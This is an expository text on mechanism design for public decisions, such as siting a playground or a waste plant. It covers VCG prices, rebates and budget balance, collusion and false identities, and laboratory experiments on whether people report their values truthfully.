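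## Leftover money, opting out and collusion

The three households pay the town 6.5, 12.5 and 20 for a playground at (2, 3), a total of 39. If this money leaves the group, their total loss is 117, including the 78 they lose from distance. They would lose the same amount if the town built at (0, 0), the coordinate-wise median, and charged nothing. For this group, the auction is therefore better than the median only if the 39 benefits someone.

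### Handing the money back

Suppose the town returns the 39 in equal shares of 13. C's total cost falls from 60 to 47, but C now gets back a third of any extra payments its report causes. If C reports a peak at (−1.5, 13.5), the playground moves to (1.5, 4.5) and the payments rise to 76.5, of which C gets back 25.5. C loses 22.5 from distance and pays 45, so the lie lowers its total cost from 47 to 42. The combined distance losses of A and B rise from 38 to 63.

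A participant can even create a surplus where honest reports produce none. Ephrati and Rosenschein gave an example in 1991 with three software agents that choose how to stack some blocks. With honest reports, nobody pays and one of the agents gets a result it values at 1. By misreporting, that agent gets a result it values at 0 but makes the other two pay 2 each. Its equal share of that money is 1.33, which is more than the 1 it gets by reporting honestly.

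By Holmström's theorem, the only rebates that keep the auction strategy-proof are those that don't depend on the recipient's own report. The question is whether these rebates can add up to exactly the money collected.

### Why the books rarely balance

A strategy-proof mechanism that always picks the best outcome can't always balance its budget if participants may value the outcomes in any way. *Efficiency and budget balance in general quasi-linear domains* (Nath and Sandholm, 2019) traces this result to Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont, who proved it in 1979.

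A case with three households shows why. They are deciding whether to turn a field into a playground. Each household either gains 1 from the playground or loses 3, and leaving the field alone is worth 0. The auction raises money only when exactly one household objects. The playground's total value is then 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, so the town leaves the field alone, and the objector pays 2, the total the other two would have gained.

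There are eight possible combinations of reports. The town collects 2 + 2 + 2 + 0 = 6 across the four with an odd number of objectors, and nothing across the four with an even number. A household's rebate is the same whether or not that household objects, so every rebate in the odd combinations also appears in the even ones. The rebates therefore have the same total in both groups, so they can't equal the amount collected in every combination.

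### The exception for squared losses

Rebates can return all the money if the town can divide it into parts that each depend on only some of the participants, since it can then give each part to somebody who had no influence on it. Squared losses allow this. Each participant pays d²/(n − 1), where d is the distance from their peak to the site. Because the site is the average of the peaks, the squared distances to it add up to the squared distances between all pairs of peaks, divided by n. The total payment is therefore

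(sum over all pairs of the squared distance between their peaks) / (n(n − 1))

Each term depends on only two participants, so the town can share it equally among the other n − 2. Participant i then receives the sum of the squared distances between the others' peaks, divided by n(n − 1)(n − 2), which is 6 for three households.

| Household | Price | Squared distance between the other two peaks | Rebate | Net payment |
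|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.5 | 117 | 19.5 | −13 |
| B | 12.5 | 81 | 13.5 | −1 |
| C | 20 | 36 | 6 | 14 |

The net payments add up to zero. A household's net payment also equals the difference between its squared distance from the site and the group's average squared distance, divided by n − 2. The average is 26, so A, whose squared distance is 13, receives 13, and C, whose squared distance is 40, pays 14. Counting distance and money together, A loses nothing, B loses 24 and C loses 54.

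In *A Differential Approach to Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*, Laffont and Maskin (1980) credit this exception to Groves and Loeb (1975) and prove that balance is impossible for two participants whenever each can always shift the outcome slightly by changing their report. With squared losses, balance fails for two participants because there is no third person to receive the pair's money.

Suppose two households' peaks can each be at 0 or 10. If the peaks are the same, nobody pays, so the rebates must add up to 0. If they differ, the site is 5 and each household pays 25, so the rebates must add up to 50. Each household's rebate depends only on the other's peak, so it has two possible values. Each value occurs once in the two cases where the peaks agree and once in the two cases where they differ. The same four rebates would have to total both 0 and 100, so no rebates can return exactly what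 the households pay in every case.

The exception holds only when everyone's loss is equally steep and the town knows this in advance. Laffont and Maskin show that balance fails for a family of quadratic valuations whose steepness varies from person to person, and they list several other families for which it fails. They conjecture that the equally steep quadratic case is the only nontrivial exception.

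Suppose the town lets households report their steepness as well and still pays the rebates in the table, which total 39. If C's losses are twice as steep as the others', the town collects 66 and keeps 27. If C doesn't mind distance at all, the playground goes to (3, 0) and the town collects only 18. Nobody has a reason to lie in either case, but in the second the town has to cover a shortfall of 21.

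### Ignoring one participant

With other valuations, a town that insists on a balanced budget has to accept a worse site. Nath and Sandholm study rules that don't use chance and don't depend on how the outcomes are labelled. They assume that there are at least three outcomes and that each participant may attach any values within a fixed range to them. They prove that any such rule that is strategy-proof and always balances its budget must ignore the reports of at least one participant, whom they call a sink. The sink receives the money that the others pay.

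If A is the sink, the town builds at (3, 4.5), halfway between B and C. B and C pay 29.25 each, and A receives the 58.5. The total loss from distance is 87.75 instead of 78. If C is the sink, the town builds at (3, 0) and the total loss is 108. C receives 18 but loses 90 from distance, so it ends up 72 worse off, compared with 60 in the auction without rebates. Nath and Sandholm point out that a sink never has to pay but may not receive enough to make up for the chosen location.

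Let M be the width of the range of possible values. Ignoring one participant lowers the group's total welfare by at most M, because the outcome is the best one for everybody else and the sink can't lose more than M. Nath and Sandholm prove that no rule of this kind has a lower worst-case loss. The loss per person is at most M/n, so it matters less as the group grows. Letting the town keep some of the money doesn't help much, since they also find that the worst-case combination of lost welfare and leftover money per person can't shrink faster than 1/n.

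The town could also draw the sink by lot. If there are more outcomes than participants, as on a map, this doesn't improve the worst case, but the typical case can be much better. Nath and Sandholm simulated groups of 10 to 210 people using real ratings of films and jokes, and found losses 5 to 100 times smaller than the worst case. With squared losses, drawing the sink with equal odds raises the expected total loss above the minimum by a fraction 1/(n − 1)², which is 25% for the three households and 1% for a group of eleven.

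### Returning part of the money

If the town wants to keep the best site, it can settle for returning most of the money. Wang, Zuo and Guo (2021), in *Redistribution in Public Project Problems via Neural Networks*, credit the computer scientist Ruggiero Cavallo with suggesting that the organiser run the ordinary auction, then hand back as much as possible through rebates that don't depend on the recipient's own report and never total more than the money collected.

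One way to do this is to find, for each household, the smallest surplus that any report from it could have produced, given the other households' reports, and to give the household a third of that amount. Given the peaks of A and B, the surplus is smallest, at 9, when C's peak is halfway between them, so C gets 3. By the same calculation, A gets 9.75 and B gets 6.75. The town returns 19.5, half of the 39, and can't run a deficit because no household gets more than a third of the actual surplus.

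This method also works when the losses aren't squared, but it can return very little. If C could have reported any steepness as well as a peak, it might have claimed a loss nine times as steep as the others', with a peak halfway between A and B, and the surplus would have been 1.8. With no limit on the steepness, the smallest possible surplus is practically zero, and so is C's rebate.

In 2009, Mingyu Guo and Vincent Conitzer found the rebates with the best possible worst-case performance for auctions of identical items. Good rebates have proved harder to find for decisions about public projects. *Worst-Case VCG Redistribution Mechanism Design Based on the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Guo, 2023) uses neural networks for the simplest such decision, whether a group should build something like a bridge. A network calculates each person's rebate from the other people's reports, so honesty remains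 the best strategy however badly the network performs. An exact optimiser then searches for the reports at which the rebates do worst, and the network trains on them.

Guo measures the welfare that people keep after all payments as a share of the best possible welfare. For four people, no rebates can guarantee a share above two thirds. The best earlier design guaranteed 0.625, and Guo's network comes within 0.0001 of the limit. For five people, the limit is 0.714, and the network raises the guarantee from 0.600 to within 0.0001 of it. The exact search for the worst case was important because random tests can miss it. For one ten-person network, the lowest share in a test on 10,000 random sets of reports was 0.765, but the true worst case was 0.685.

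Average results are much better. Wang, Zuo and Guo drew people's values at random between zero and the full cost of the project. With their networks, three people kept about 92% of the best possible welfare, and ten people kept 99.7%. These percentages apply to yes-or-no projects, and a town choosing a site would have to train and test its own network.

Large groups hardly need rebates, because individual payments shrink as the group grows. If a hundred households lived at each of the three peaks, all 300 would together pay about 26, or less than 0.09 each.

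### Sending the money elsewhere

Ephrati and Rosenschein, who studied software agents that have to agree on a joint action, proposed giving the money to agents with no stake in the decision. They divide the population into separate voting groups of agents whose goals concern the same objects, and every agent that owes a payment distributes it among agents outside its group.

If two neighbourhoods in a town each want a playground, each could run its own auction and send the proceeds to the other. A household's report then has no effect on the money it receives, and no money leaves the town. This only works if the neighbourhoods don't care about each other's playgrounds. Ephrati and Rosenschein suggest that agents without a common currency could settle their debts by working for others later, but leave open whether an agent could keep joining new groups to avoid the work.

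Another method charges participants for the harm their reports can be expected to do, instead of the harm they actually do. Tideman and Plassmann attribute it to Kenneth Arrow and, independently, to Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet, who all published it in 1979. Suppose the town and the households all expect the other households' peaks to average (3, 3).

1. For three households with squared losses, the expected VCG price is 2/9 of the squared distance from the reported peak to (3, 3), plus a constant that the town can drop. A and B are charged 4 each, and C is charged 10.
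2. The town passes each household's charge on to the other two in equal halves. A and B therefore receive 7 each, and C receives 4.
3. The net payments are −3, −3 and 6, which add up to zero.

The budget always balances, because a household's charge depends only on its own report and on the shared expectation. But reporting honestly is now best only on average, and only for a household that expects the others to be honest and shares the town's beliefs about them. If C knows that A and B both live on the street and that their peaks average (3, 0), it can report (0, 11) instead of (0, 9) and save 1.33.

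Tideman and Plassmann call the need for shared beliefs the major shortcoming of this method. Hellwig's *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences* (2021) shows that the payments can also cover the cost of building, but that honesty may no longer be the best policy if people's preferences follow a different pattern from the one the designer assumed. He also proves that for more than two people, no rule that treats everyone alike can always make the right decision about a yes-or-no project, balance the budget and keep honesty the best policy on average, whatever pattern preferences follow.

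### When a household would rather stay out

In the VCG auction, an honest participant never ends up worse off than if they had stayed away and let the others choose the site, free of charge. Let x* be the chosen point and y the point that is best for the others. An honest participant's final utility is the group's total value at x* minus the others' total value at y. Because x* is the best point for the whole group, the group's total value at x* is at least as high as at y. The participant's utility is therefore at least the group's total value at y minus the others' total value at y, which is the participant's own value for y.

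For example, C ends up with a cost of 60. If C stayed away, the others would build at (3, 0) and C would lose 90.

The guarantee compares the result with the site that the others would choose, not with having no playground. Suppose a playground is worth 50 to each household, minus the squared distance to it. At (2, 3) the total value is 150 − 78 = 72, so the town should build it. But C gets only 50 − 40 = 10 from the playground and pays 20, so it would rather have no playground. Adding "no playground" as an option doesn't help C, because the others outweigh it. Even with the rebate of 6, C would be 4 worse off than without a playground.

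The problem becomes more serious when the group also has to pay for construction. Suppose a playground costs 90 and three households value it at 50, 50 and 0, so it is worth building. If each household has to pay a fixed share of 30, the third pays 30 for something it doesn't want. The town could instead drop the shares and include the cost in the organiser's own function, f. The first two households then pay 40 each, which is the cost minus the other households' total value of 50, and the third pays nothing. No household is worse off than it would be without the playground, but the town collects only 80 of the 90 it needs.

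It can't close the gap by basing each household's share on its stated value, because that would reward lying again. Ephrati and Rosenschein note that shares based on goals agents declared before the vote have the same problem. Hellwig explains that the difficulty is general. People who value a project highly could pretend not to, so a voluntary scheme has to leave them part of their gain, and the remaining contributions may not cover the cost. The expected-externality payments also have this problem, because people who don't yet know how much they will value the project would accept the scheme, but some would want to leave once they found out.

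How much people can demand depends on what happens if they refuse. Most of this research assumes that anyone can block the project. Grüner, in *Public Goods, Participation Constraints and Democracy*, assumes instead that the group would fall back on a majority vote and split the cost equally. In the example, the third household would lose that vote and pay 30 anyway, so it might accept a scheme that charged it less. Grüner finds that in some cases, but not all, there is a scheme that chooses the best outcome and that everybody prefers to the vote.

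### Paying a host

The standard prices never compensate anybody, because they can't be negative. Suppose a waste plant has to go to one of three villages, where the nuisance would be 30, 50 and 80 respectively. The auction puts it in the first village, which receives no money. The other two pay 30 each, because if either one had not taken part, the plant would have gone there and caused no nuisance to the remaining two.

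The town can promise in advance that the host will receive a fixed amount from each of the other villages, and ask the villages to include this in their bids. The auction remains strategy-proof because the promise doesn't depend on the reports, and it can't run a deficit because the compensation only moves money between villages.

| Promised by each other village | Host's price | Host keeps | Each other village pays in total | Left over |
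|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| 15 | 0 | 30 | 15 | 0 |
| 30 | 40 | 20 | 30 | 40 |

A promise of 15 works here because it covers the host's nuisance of 30 and leaves no surplus. With a promise of 30, the host ends up with less, because hosting becomes so attractive that the host has to pay for taking the plant away from the second village. The organiser has to choose the amount without knowing the nuisance costs, and if it looks at the bids first, the villages have a reason to exaggerate.

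### Collusion and false identities

In a strategy-proof auction, no bidder can gain by lying alone, but two who cooperate can still gain. Suppose three households live at 0 on a road and two live at 10, and each loses 1 per unit of distance from a new playground. If everyone reports honestly, the playground goes to 0, nobody pays, and the two households at 10 lose 10 each.

If both of them claim a loss of 100 per unit, the playground moves to 10. Neither pays anything, because if one of them were absent, the other's claim would keep the playground there. They save 10 each, and the three households at 0 lose 30 in total. The plan needs no side payments, and neither partner gains by backing out once the other has made the claim. The risk is that only one of them exaggerates, in which case the playground still moves to 10, but that household pays 20 to save 10.

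A single household at 10 can do the same if it registers under two names and claims 100 per unit under each. Under one name, it would have to pay 30 to move the playground. In the original example, C could benefit from a second identity without exaggerating. If it reports its true peak twice, the playground moves to (1.5, 4.5), C pays 7.5 for each identity, and its total cost falls from 60 to 37.5.

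People who can pay each other have smaller and less visible ways to cooperate. If C reports a peak at (0.8, 8.4) instead of (0, 9), this costs C 0.33 and saves B 4.83, because the playground moves closer to B and B's price falls. If B pays C 2 to do this, both gain. Laffont and Maskin prove that when everyone's report can affect the outcome, no strategy-proof rule that always chooses the best outcome can prevent such deals, even if it only has to prevent them between one particular pair.

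Returning all the money prevents collusion by the whole group. Without rebates, the three households could all report a peak at (2, 3), get the playground there and avoid paying the 39. With the Groves-Loeb rebates, the group already gets the 39 back, so it gains nothing by colluding.

The known defences against smaller groups all have a price:

- **Checking identities.** The town can accept one bid per household on the property register. This stops false names but excludes people who aren't on the register, and it does nothing about neighbours who make a deal.
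- **Treating allies as one bidder.** If the town knows that the two households at 10 belong together, it can charge them jointly for the harm they do. They would then have to pay 30 to save 20. The town can only do this with alliances it knows about.
- **Capping claims.** If nobody may claim more than 2 per unit, the two households at 10 can still move the playground, but each pays 10 to save 10. With a cap of 2.5 they pay 5 each, so even a slightly generous cap leaves a profit. A strict one silences people with strong feelings. If a single household at 10 really lost 5 per unit, the best site would be 10, with a total loss of 30, but a cap of 2 would keep the playground at 0, where the total loss is 50.
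- **Using a median.** On a line, a median rule withstands joint lies but ignores how strongly people feel. Hellwig reports that for single-peaked preferences, the rules that withstand joint lies are exactly those that amount to a series of yes-or-no votes between neighbouring outcomes. The town also still has to check identities, although a household at 10 would need four names to outvote three neighbours at 0, and not just two.

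A large population offers little protection against collusion if the town accepts claims of any size. Laffont and Maskin cite a result by Green and Laffont that in a large population, a small group is very unlikely to gain much per person by misreporting, so such groups won't form if organising them costs something. Larger colluding groups have members who leave the work to others. But with 300 households at 0 and 200 at 10, two households at 10 that each claim a loss of 1,000 per unit still move the playground to 10 and pay nothing.

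## What people did in experiments and siting auctions

Under a strategy-proof rule, people can do no better than to report their true values, but they may not realize this. To test this in the laboratory, economists tell each participant how much every outcome is worth to them and pay them accordingly. Because the experimenters set the true values, they can count how many people report them. Brown, Stephenson and Velez (2024) describe the results as varied, with low rates of truthful reporting even in Vickrey's second-price auction.

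### Yes-or-no projects

The simplest tests use the pivotal mechanism, the VCG auction for deciding whether to carry out one project. People report a positive number if they gain from the project and a negative number if they lose. The project goes ahead if the reports sum to zero or more, and only people whose reports change the decision pay.

Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac (2000), in *Experiments with the Pivot Process for Providing Public Goods*, explained this rule to groups of five or ten people, each of whom knew only their own value. According to Healy (2005), in *Learning Dynamics for Mechanism Design*, about one report in ten was truthful, and 13 of the 20 subjects never reported their true value. Attiyeh and colleagues found the failure much more expensive than they had expected and did not determine its cause. They concluded that the mechanism did not deserve further practical consideration.

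Mori and Kawagoe (2001) proposed that people have trouble discovering that only the truth is always best because, in any particular situation, some false reports earn exactly as much as the truth. Suppose a playground would cause household 1 a loss of 6. The table shows household 1's final result, including any payment, for several reports by household 1 and its only neighbour.

| Household 1 reports | Neighbour reports 8 | Neighbour reports 5 | Neighbour reports 1 |
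|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −8 | −5 | −1 |
| −6 (the truth) | −6 | −5 | −1 |
| −2 | −6 | −6 | −1 |
| 2 | −6 | −6 | −6 |

A truthful report never does worse than any other, but in every column at least one false report does equally well. If the neighbour always reports 8, household 1 could report 2 for years and lose nothing.

*The Pivotal Mechanism Versus the Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (Homma, Shen and colleagues, 2018) reports that 16% of the bids in Mori and Kawagoe's experiment were truthful when people received only an explanation of the rule, and 47% were truthful when they also received payoff tables.

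### When every lie costs something

Cason, Saijo and colleagues (2006), in *Secure Implementation Experiments*, tested whether people misreport because some lies don't lower their payoff. They compared the pivotal mechanism, which allows such lies, with an auction that doesn't. Saijo and Yamato (2007) describe the experiment in detail in a Japanese article, *セキュア遂行* ("Secure Implementation"). Eighty students in Tokyo and at Purdue University in the United States took part, 40 for each mechanism. They played in pairs for eight or ten rounds, with a new partner each time. The experimenters didn't explain the rules and showed each student only a table of their own payoffs for 25 possible reports by each player.

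In the pivotal version, one player lost 6 from a project and the other gained 8, so the project was worth carrying out. If both players were honest, the second paid 6. Against an honest partner, the first player could earn as much as by telling the truth with 11 of 25 reports, and the second player could with 15.

The other version was a location auction on a line. The two players had peaks at 12 and 17 on a scale from 0 to 24, with squared losses. The outcome was the average of the reported peaks, and each player paid the other's loss, calculated from the other's report. The experimenters left out the part of the VCG price that a player's own report can't affect, which doesn't change the incentives. If the player with the peak at 12 reports 10 and the other reports 17, the outcome moves from 14.5 to 13.5. The first player's loss from distance falls from 6.25 to 2.25, but their payment rises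 from 6.25 to 12.25, so lying leaves them worse off by 2. Misreporting by e units lowers a player's payoff by e²/2, whatever the other player reports.

Both players chose a best strategy in 90 of 180 pairings (50%) in the pivotal version and in 146 of 180 (81%) in the location auction.

Saijo and Yamato attribute the difference to Nash equilibria, which are combinations of reports where nobody can gain by changing only their own. In the location auction, honest reporting is the only equilibrium. The pivotal version has 327 equilibria among its 625 combinations, and 165 of them lead to the wrong decision. For example, suppose the first player, who would lose 6 from the project, claims a loss of 15, and the second claims to be indifferent. The project doesn't go ahead and nobody pays. The first player has avoided the loss, and the second would have to pay 15 to get a project worth 8 to them,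 so neither gains by changing their report. Together they are 4 better off than if both had been honest, because the project would then have gone ahead with a combined benefit of 2, but the second player would have paid 6 that the first didn't receive.

The pairs rarely ended up in such an equilibrium, though. Of the 90 pairings in which at least one player departed from the best strategies, 60 were equilibria with the right decision and one was an equilibrium with the wrong one. In the other 29, at least one player could have done better, and the project did not go ahead in any of them. So the decision was right in 150 of the 180 pairings, and all but one of the wrong decisions came from players' mistakes.

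The experiment can't show whether people were more honest in the location auction because it has only one equilibrium or because their tables had an obvious highest number. Either way, the result is encouraging for auctions in which people report only a peak and everyone's loss is equally steep. But Saijo and Yamato note that people hardly ever use payoff tables for real decisions, and that a mechanism that works with tables may still fail once people have to understand its rules.

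They also explain why the other mechanisms are harder to repair. When there is a finite list of options and people may value them in any way, every strategy-proof mechanism that always picks the best option also has equilibria with other outcomes. A town that replaces its map with a list of approved sites therefore can't avoid these equilibria without restricting what people may report.

### Lying without changing the outcome

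When people also report how steep their losses are, they can again lie in the location auction without losing anything. Suppose C, whose true peak is (0, 9), reports a peak at (1, 6) and losses twice as steep as they really are. If A and B are honest, the playground still goes to (2, 3). C's price depends only on the chosen site and the other households' reports, so C still pays 20. If people can report whole functions, C has countless such lies, since any function that leaves the highest total at (2, 3) gives C the same result.

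Healy tested what people do with this freedom. Groups of five chose how much of a public good to provide, which could be any amount from zero up. Each person's value for an amount y was b·y − a·y², and only they knew their own a and b. They had to report both numbers to the auction. Twenty undergraduates at the California Institute of Technology played 50 rounds, always with the same four partners and the same values. Instead of a table, they had an on-screen calculator that showed the result of any reports they typed in. A town could offer its residents something similar.

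Both numbers were truthful in 54% of the reports over all rounds and in 59% of those from the last ten rounds. People differed widely. Half of the twenty participants were honest in at least nine of the last ten rounds, while three were never honest and three more were honest only twice in the whole experiment.

Many of the false reports were close to ones that would have left the person's outcome unchanged. For a given set of reports from the others, the reports that do this form a straight line through the truth on a graph of b against a. For example, if everyone reports honestly, the group should provide 4.81 units. A person whose true numbers are a = 1 and b = 34 gets the same amount at the same price by reporting a = 2 and b = 43.6. Healy predicted each person's line from the average of the others' reports in the previous five rounds. Half of the false reports lay within 1.3 degrees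 of the predicted line, and 81% within 10 degrees. The fit was almost as good after he left out people who had misreported only one of the two numbers.

In each of the 200 rounds, at least one of the five group members was not honest. Yet the average amount was statistically indistinguishable from the best amount in 43 of the 50 periods.

In the playground example, false reports can still lead to the best location. Suppose B lies in the same way as C, reporting a peak at (4, 1.5) and losses twice as steep as the true ones. The weighted average of the reported peaks is then (0 + 8 + 2)/5 = 2 in one direction and (0 + 3 + 12)/5 = 3 in the other, so the playground still goes to (2, 3). Each false function has the same slope at (2, 3) as the true one, so the reported total is still highest there.

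This works only if people know roughly where the site will be. Healy's subjects could learn this from earlier rounds, but a town usually chooses a site once. If C expects the site to be at (2, 3) but B's peak turns out to be at (12, 0), the best site is (4, 3). C's lie moves it to (3.5, 3) and leaves C worse off by only 0.75, because C's guess about the site was not far off. A resident with no idea of the others' wishes has a better reason to be honest, but less chance to learn why honesty is best.

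### Good decisions and wasted money

Healy ran the same problem through four other mechanisms, with 20 new subjects for each.

| Mechanism | What happened |
|---|---|
| VCG auction | Closest to the best amount and the highest total payoffs |
| Groves-Ledyard, which adds a penalty for differing from the others | Settled close to equilibrium, second-highest payoffs |
| Voluntary contributions | Too little of the public good |
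| Equal split of the cost, with everyone free to add units | Too much of the public good |
| Walker's mechanism, which sets a personal price per unit | Never settled, and payoffs were often no better than with no public good |

In theory, both the Groves-Ledyard and Walker mechanisms reach the best amount of the public good when everyone plays the equilibrium. They differed in practice because Walker's mechanism makes people overreact to each other's last moves. Honest bidding in the VCG auction does not depend on predicting what others will do.

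The comparison favours the VCG auction in one respect, because Healy's parameters kept its wasted payments below 1% of the best possible total. He warns that the results may be sensitive to this choice. The playground auction, by contrast, collects 39 from households whose distance losses total 78.

Homma and colleagues studied a case in which the pivotal mechanism wastes much of the gain from a project. In Tokyo, 80 students played in pairs for 20 rounds, with tables that showed both players' payoffs. The project cost 20 and was worth 9 to one player and 13 to the other, a gain of 2. Under the pivotal mechanism, each player first paid half the cost. The project left the first player 1 worse off, and the second had to pay 1 for causing this loss, so honest players together kept only half of the gain.

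Both players chose a best strategy in 61% of the pairings, and the project went ahead in at least 93%. The researchers compared this with voluntary contributions, where the project goes ahead if the offers cover the cost and everyone gets their money back if they don't. In 78% of those pairings, the players offered 8 and 12, so each gained 1 and nothing was wasted.

In an earlier version of their study, Homma and colleagues found that the pivotal mechanism made the right decision significantly more often than voluntary contributions did, but that voluntary contributions left people with more money. The published version, *The pivotal mechanism versus the voluntary contribution mechanism*, reports no significant difference in how often the two made the right decision. In both versions, each player knew how much the project was worth to the other. This information makes it easy to divide the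 cost, but a town choosing a site doesn't have it.

The results of the different experiments are easier to compare side by side.

| Experiment | What people chose | What they saw | Truthful or equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attiyeh and colleagues | Yes or no | Rule | About 10% of reports |
| Mori and Kawagoe | Yes or no | Rule | 16% of reports |
| Mori and Kawagoe | Yes or no | Rule and payoff table | 47% of reports |
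| Cason and colleagues | Yes or no | Payoff table | 50% of pairs |
| Homma and colleagues | Yes or no | Table with both players' payoffs | 61% of pairs |
| Cason and colleagues | Point on a scale | Payoff table | 81% of pairs |
| Healy | Amount | Rule and calculator | 54% of reports |

The rates for pairs understate how honest individuals were, because a pair counted only if both players chose a best strategy. In the experiment by Homma and colleagues, 74% of one player's choices and 82% of the other's were best strategies. Multiplying these rates gives the 61% for pairs. By the same arithmetic, a rate of 50% for pairs corresponds to about 70% of individual choices, and 81% to about 90%.

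In theory, groups can easily manipulate the auction, but their members may need to talk to each other first. *The pivotal mechanism revisited* (2025) divided groups into two subgroups with opposite interests and told everyone what the others preferred. Although one subgroup had a simple way to collude, its members rarely did so unless the experimenters let them communicate. Neighbours can usually talk to each other, so the difficulty of colluding without communication gives a town little protection.

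### Would a median do better?

Median rules are easier to explain than VCG prices, but they allow just as many lies that leave the liar no worse off. In the office where three workers want 23, 25 and 26 °C, the median is 25 °C whether the first worker votes for 18, 23 or 24 °C. An experimenter who counted only truthful votes could conclude that the rule had failed even if it set the right temperature every time.

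Saijo and Yamato include the median among the strategy-proof rules with bad equilibria. If all three workers vote for 18 °C, the room is set to 18 °C and no worker can change that alone, even if everyone would prefer 23 °C. Three people seem unlikely to start from such votes, and the pairs in the pivotal experiment almost never settled in a bad equilibrium. Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007) nevertheless argue that strategy-proofness is not enough and that a designer should also check a rule's other equilibria.

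A median gives people less reason to be precise than an auction does. In an auction where everyone has equally steep squared losses, every error lowers the payoff of the person who makes it, while under a median most errors don't affect that person's payoff. Laboratory evidence suggests that people respond to this difference when they can see their payoffs. However, the loss from an error in the auction shrinks as the group grows, so the 81% from pairs may not hold for a whole neighbourhood.

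### Bidding to keep a facility away

In a siting auction, communities bid to decide which of them will host a facility that nobody wants. Each names the compensation it would need, and the lowest bidder gets the facility. Reporting this one number is simpler than reporting a function over a map, but whether a community does best by bidding truthfully still depends on the payment rule.

A waste plant would be a nuisance of 30, 50 and 80 to the three villages. If all three bid honestly, four ways of paying the host lead to different results.

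| Payment rule | Host receives | The other two pay | A profitable lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host gets its own bid, the others split the cost | 30 | 15 each | Village 1 bids 49 and receives 49 |
| Host gets the second-lowest bid, the others split the cost | 50 | 25 each | Village 2 bids 31 and pays 15.5 |
| Host gets the second-lowest bid from the province | 50 | 0 | None |
| Host gets its own bid, each other village pays half of its own bid | 30 | 25 and 40 | Village 2 bids 31 and pays 15.5 |

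Only the rule in which the province provides the money is strategy-proof. It is a Vickrey auction in reverse. Village 1 receives 50 for any bid below 50. Village 2 could become the host only by bidding less than 30, and the payment would then not cover its nuisance of 50. When the villages provide the money, the same prices are no longer strategy-proof, because village 2's bid sets the amount it has to help pay.

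The province's rule has the same weakness as the pivotal mechanism in the laboratory, because village 1 gets the same result whether it bids 5, 30 or 45. If its council mistakenly thinks it must ask for more to get more and bids 55, the plant goes to village 2, where it causes a nuisance of 50 instead of 30. The experiments suggest that the province should explain the rule and also show each council what it would receive for a range of rival bids.

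The last rule in the table needs no outside money, and a village can work out a safe bid without guessing what the others will do.

1. Each village bids two thirds of its nuisance. The bids are 20, 33.3 and 53.3.
2. Village 1 has the lowest bid and gets the plant. It receives 20 for a nuisance of 30, so it loses 10.
3. Villages 2 and 3 pay half of their own bids, 16.7 and 26.7. The organiser collects 43.3, pays 20 to the host and has 23.3 left over.
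4. If village 1 had not become the host, it would have paid half of 20, which is also 10. It therefore loses 10 wherever the plant goes, and no rival bid can make it lose more.

With n villages, a village's safe bid is its nuisance multiplied by (n − 1)/n. If every village makes its safe bid, the bids are in the same order as the nuisances, so the plant goes to the village with the smallest nuisance.

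The rule is still not strategy-proof, and the safe bid is not always the best one. If village 1 guesses that the next-lowest bid will be 33.3, it can bid 33 and gain 3 instead of losing 10. If village 2 guesses that village 1 will bid 20, it can bid 21 and pay 10.5 instead of 16.7. If both do this, village 2 has the lowest bid and gets the plant, receiving 21 for a nuisance of 50.
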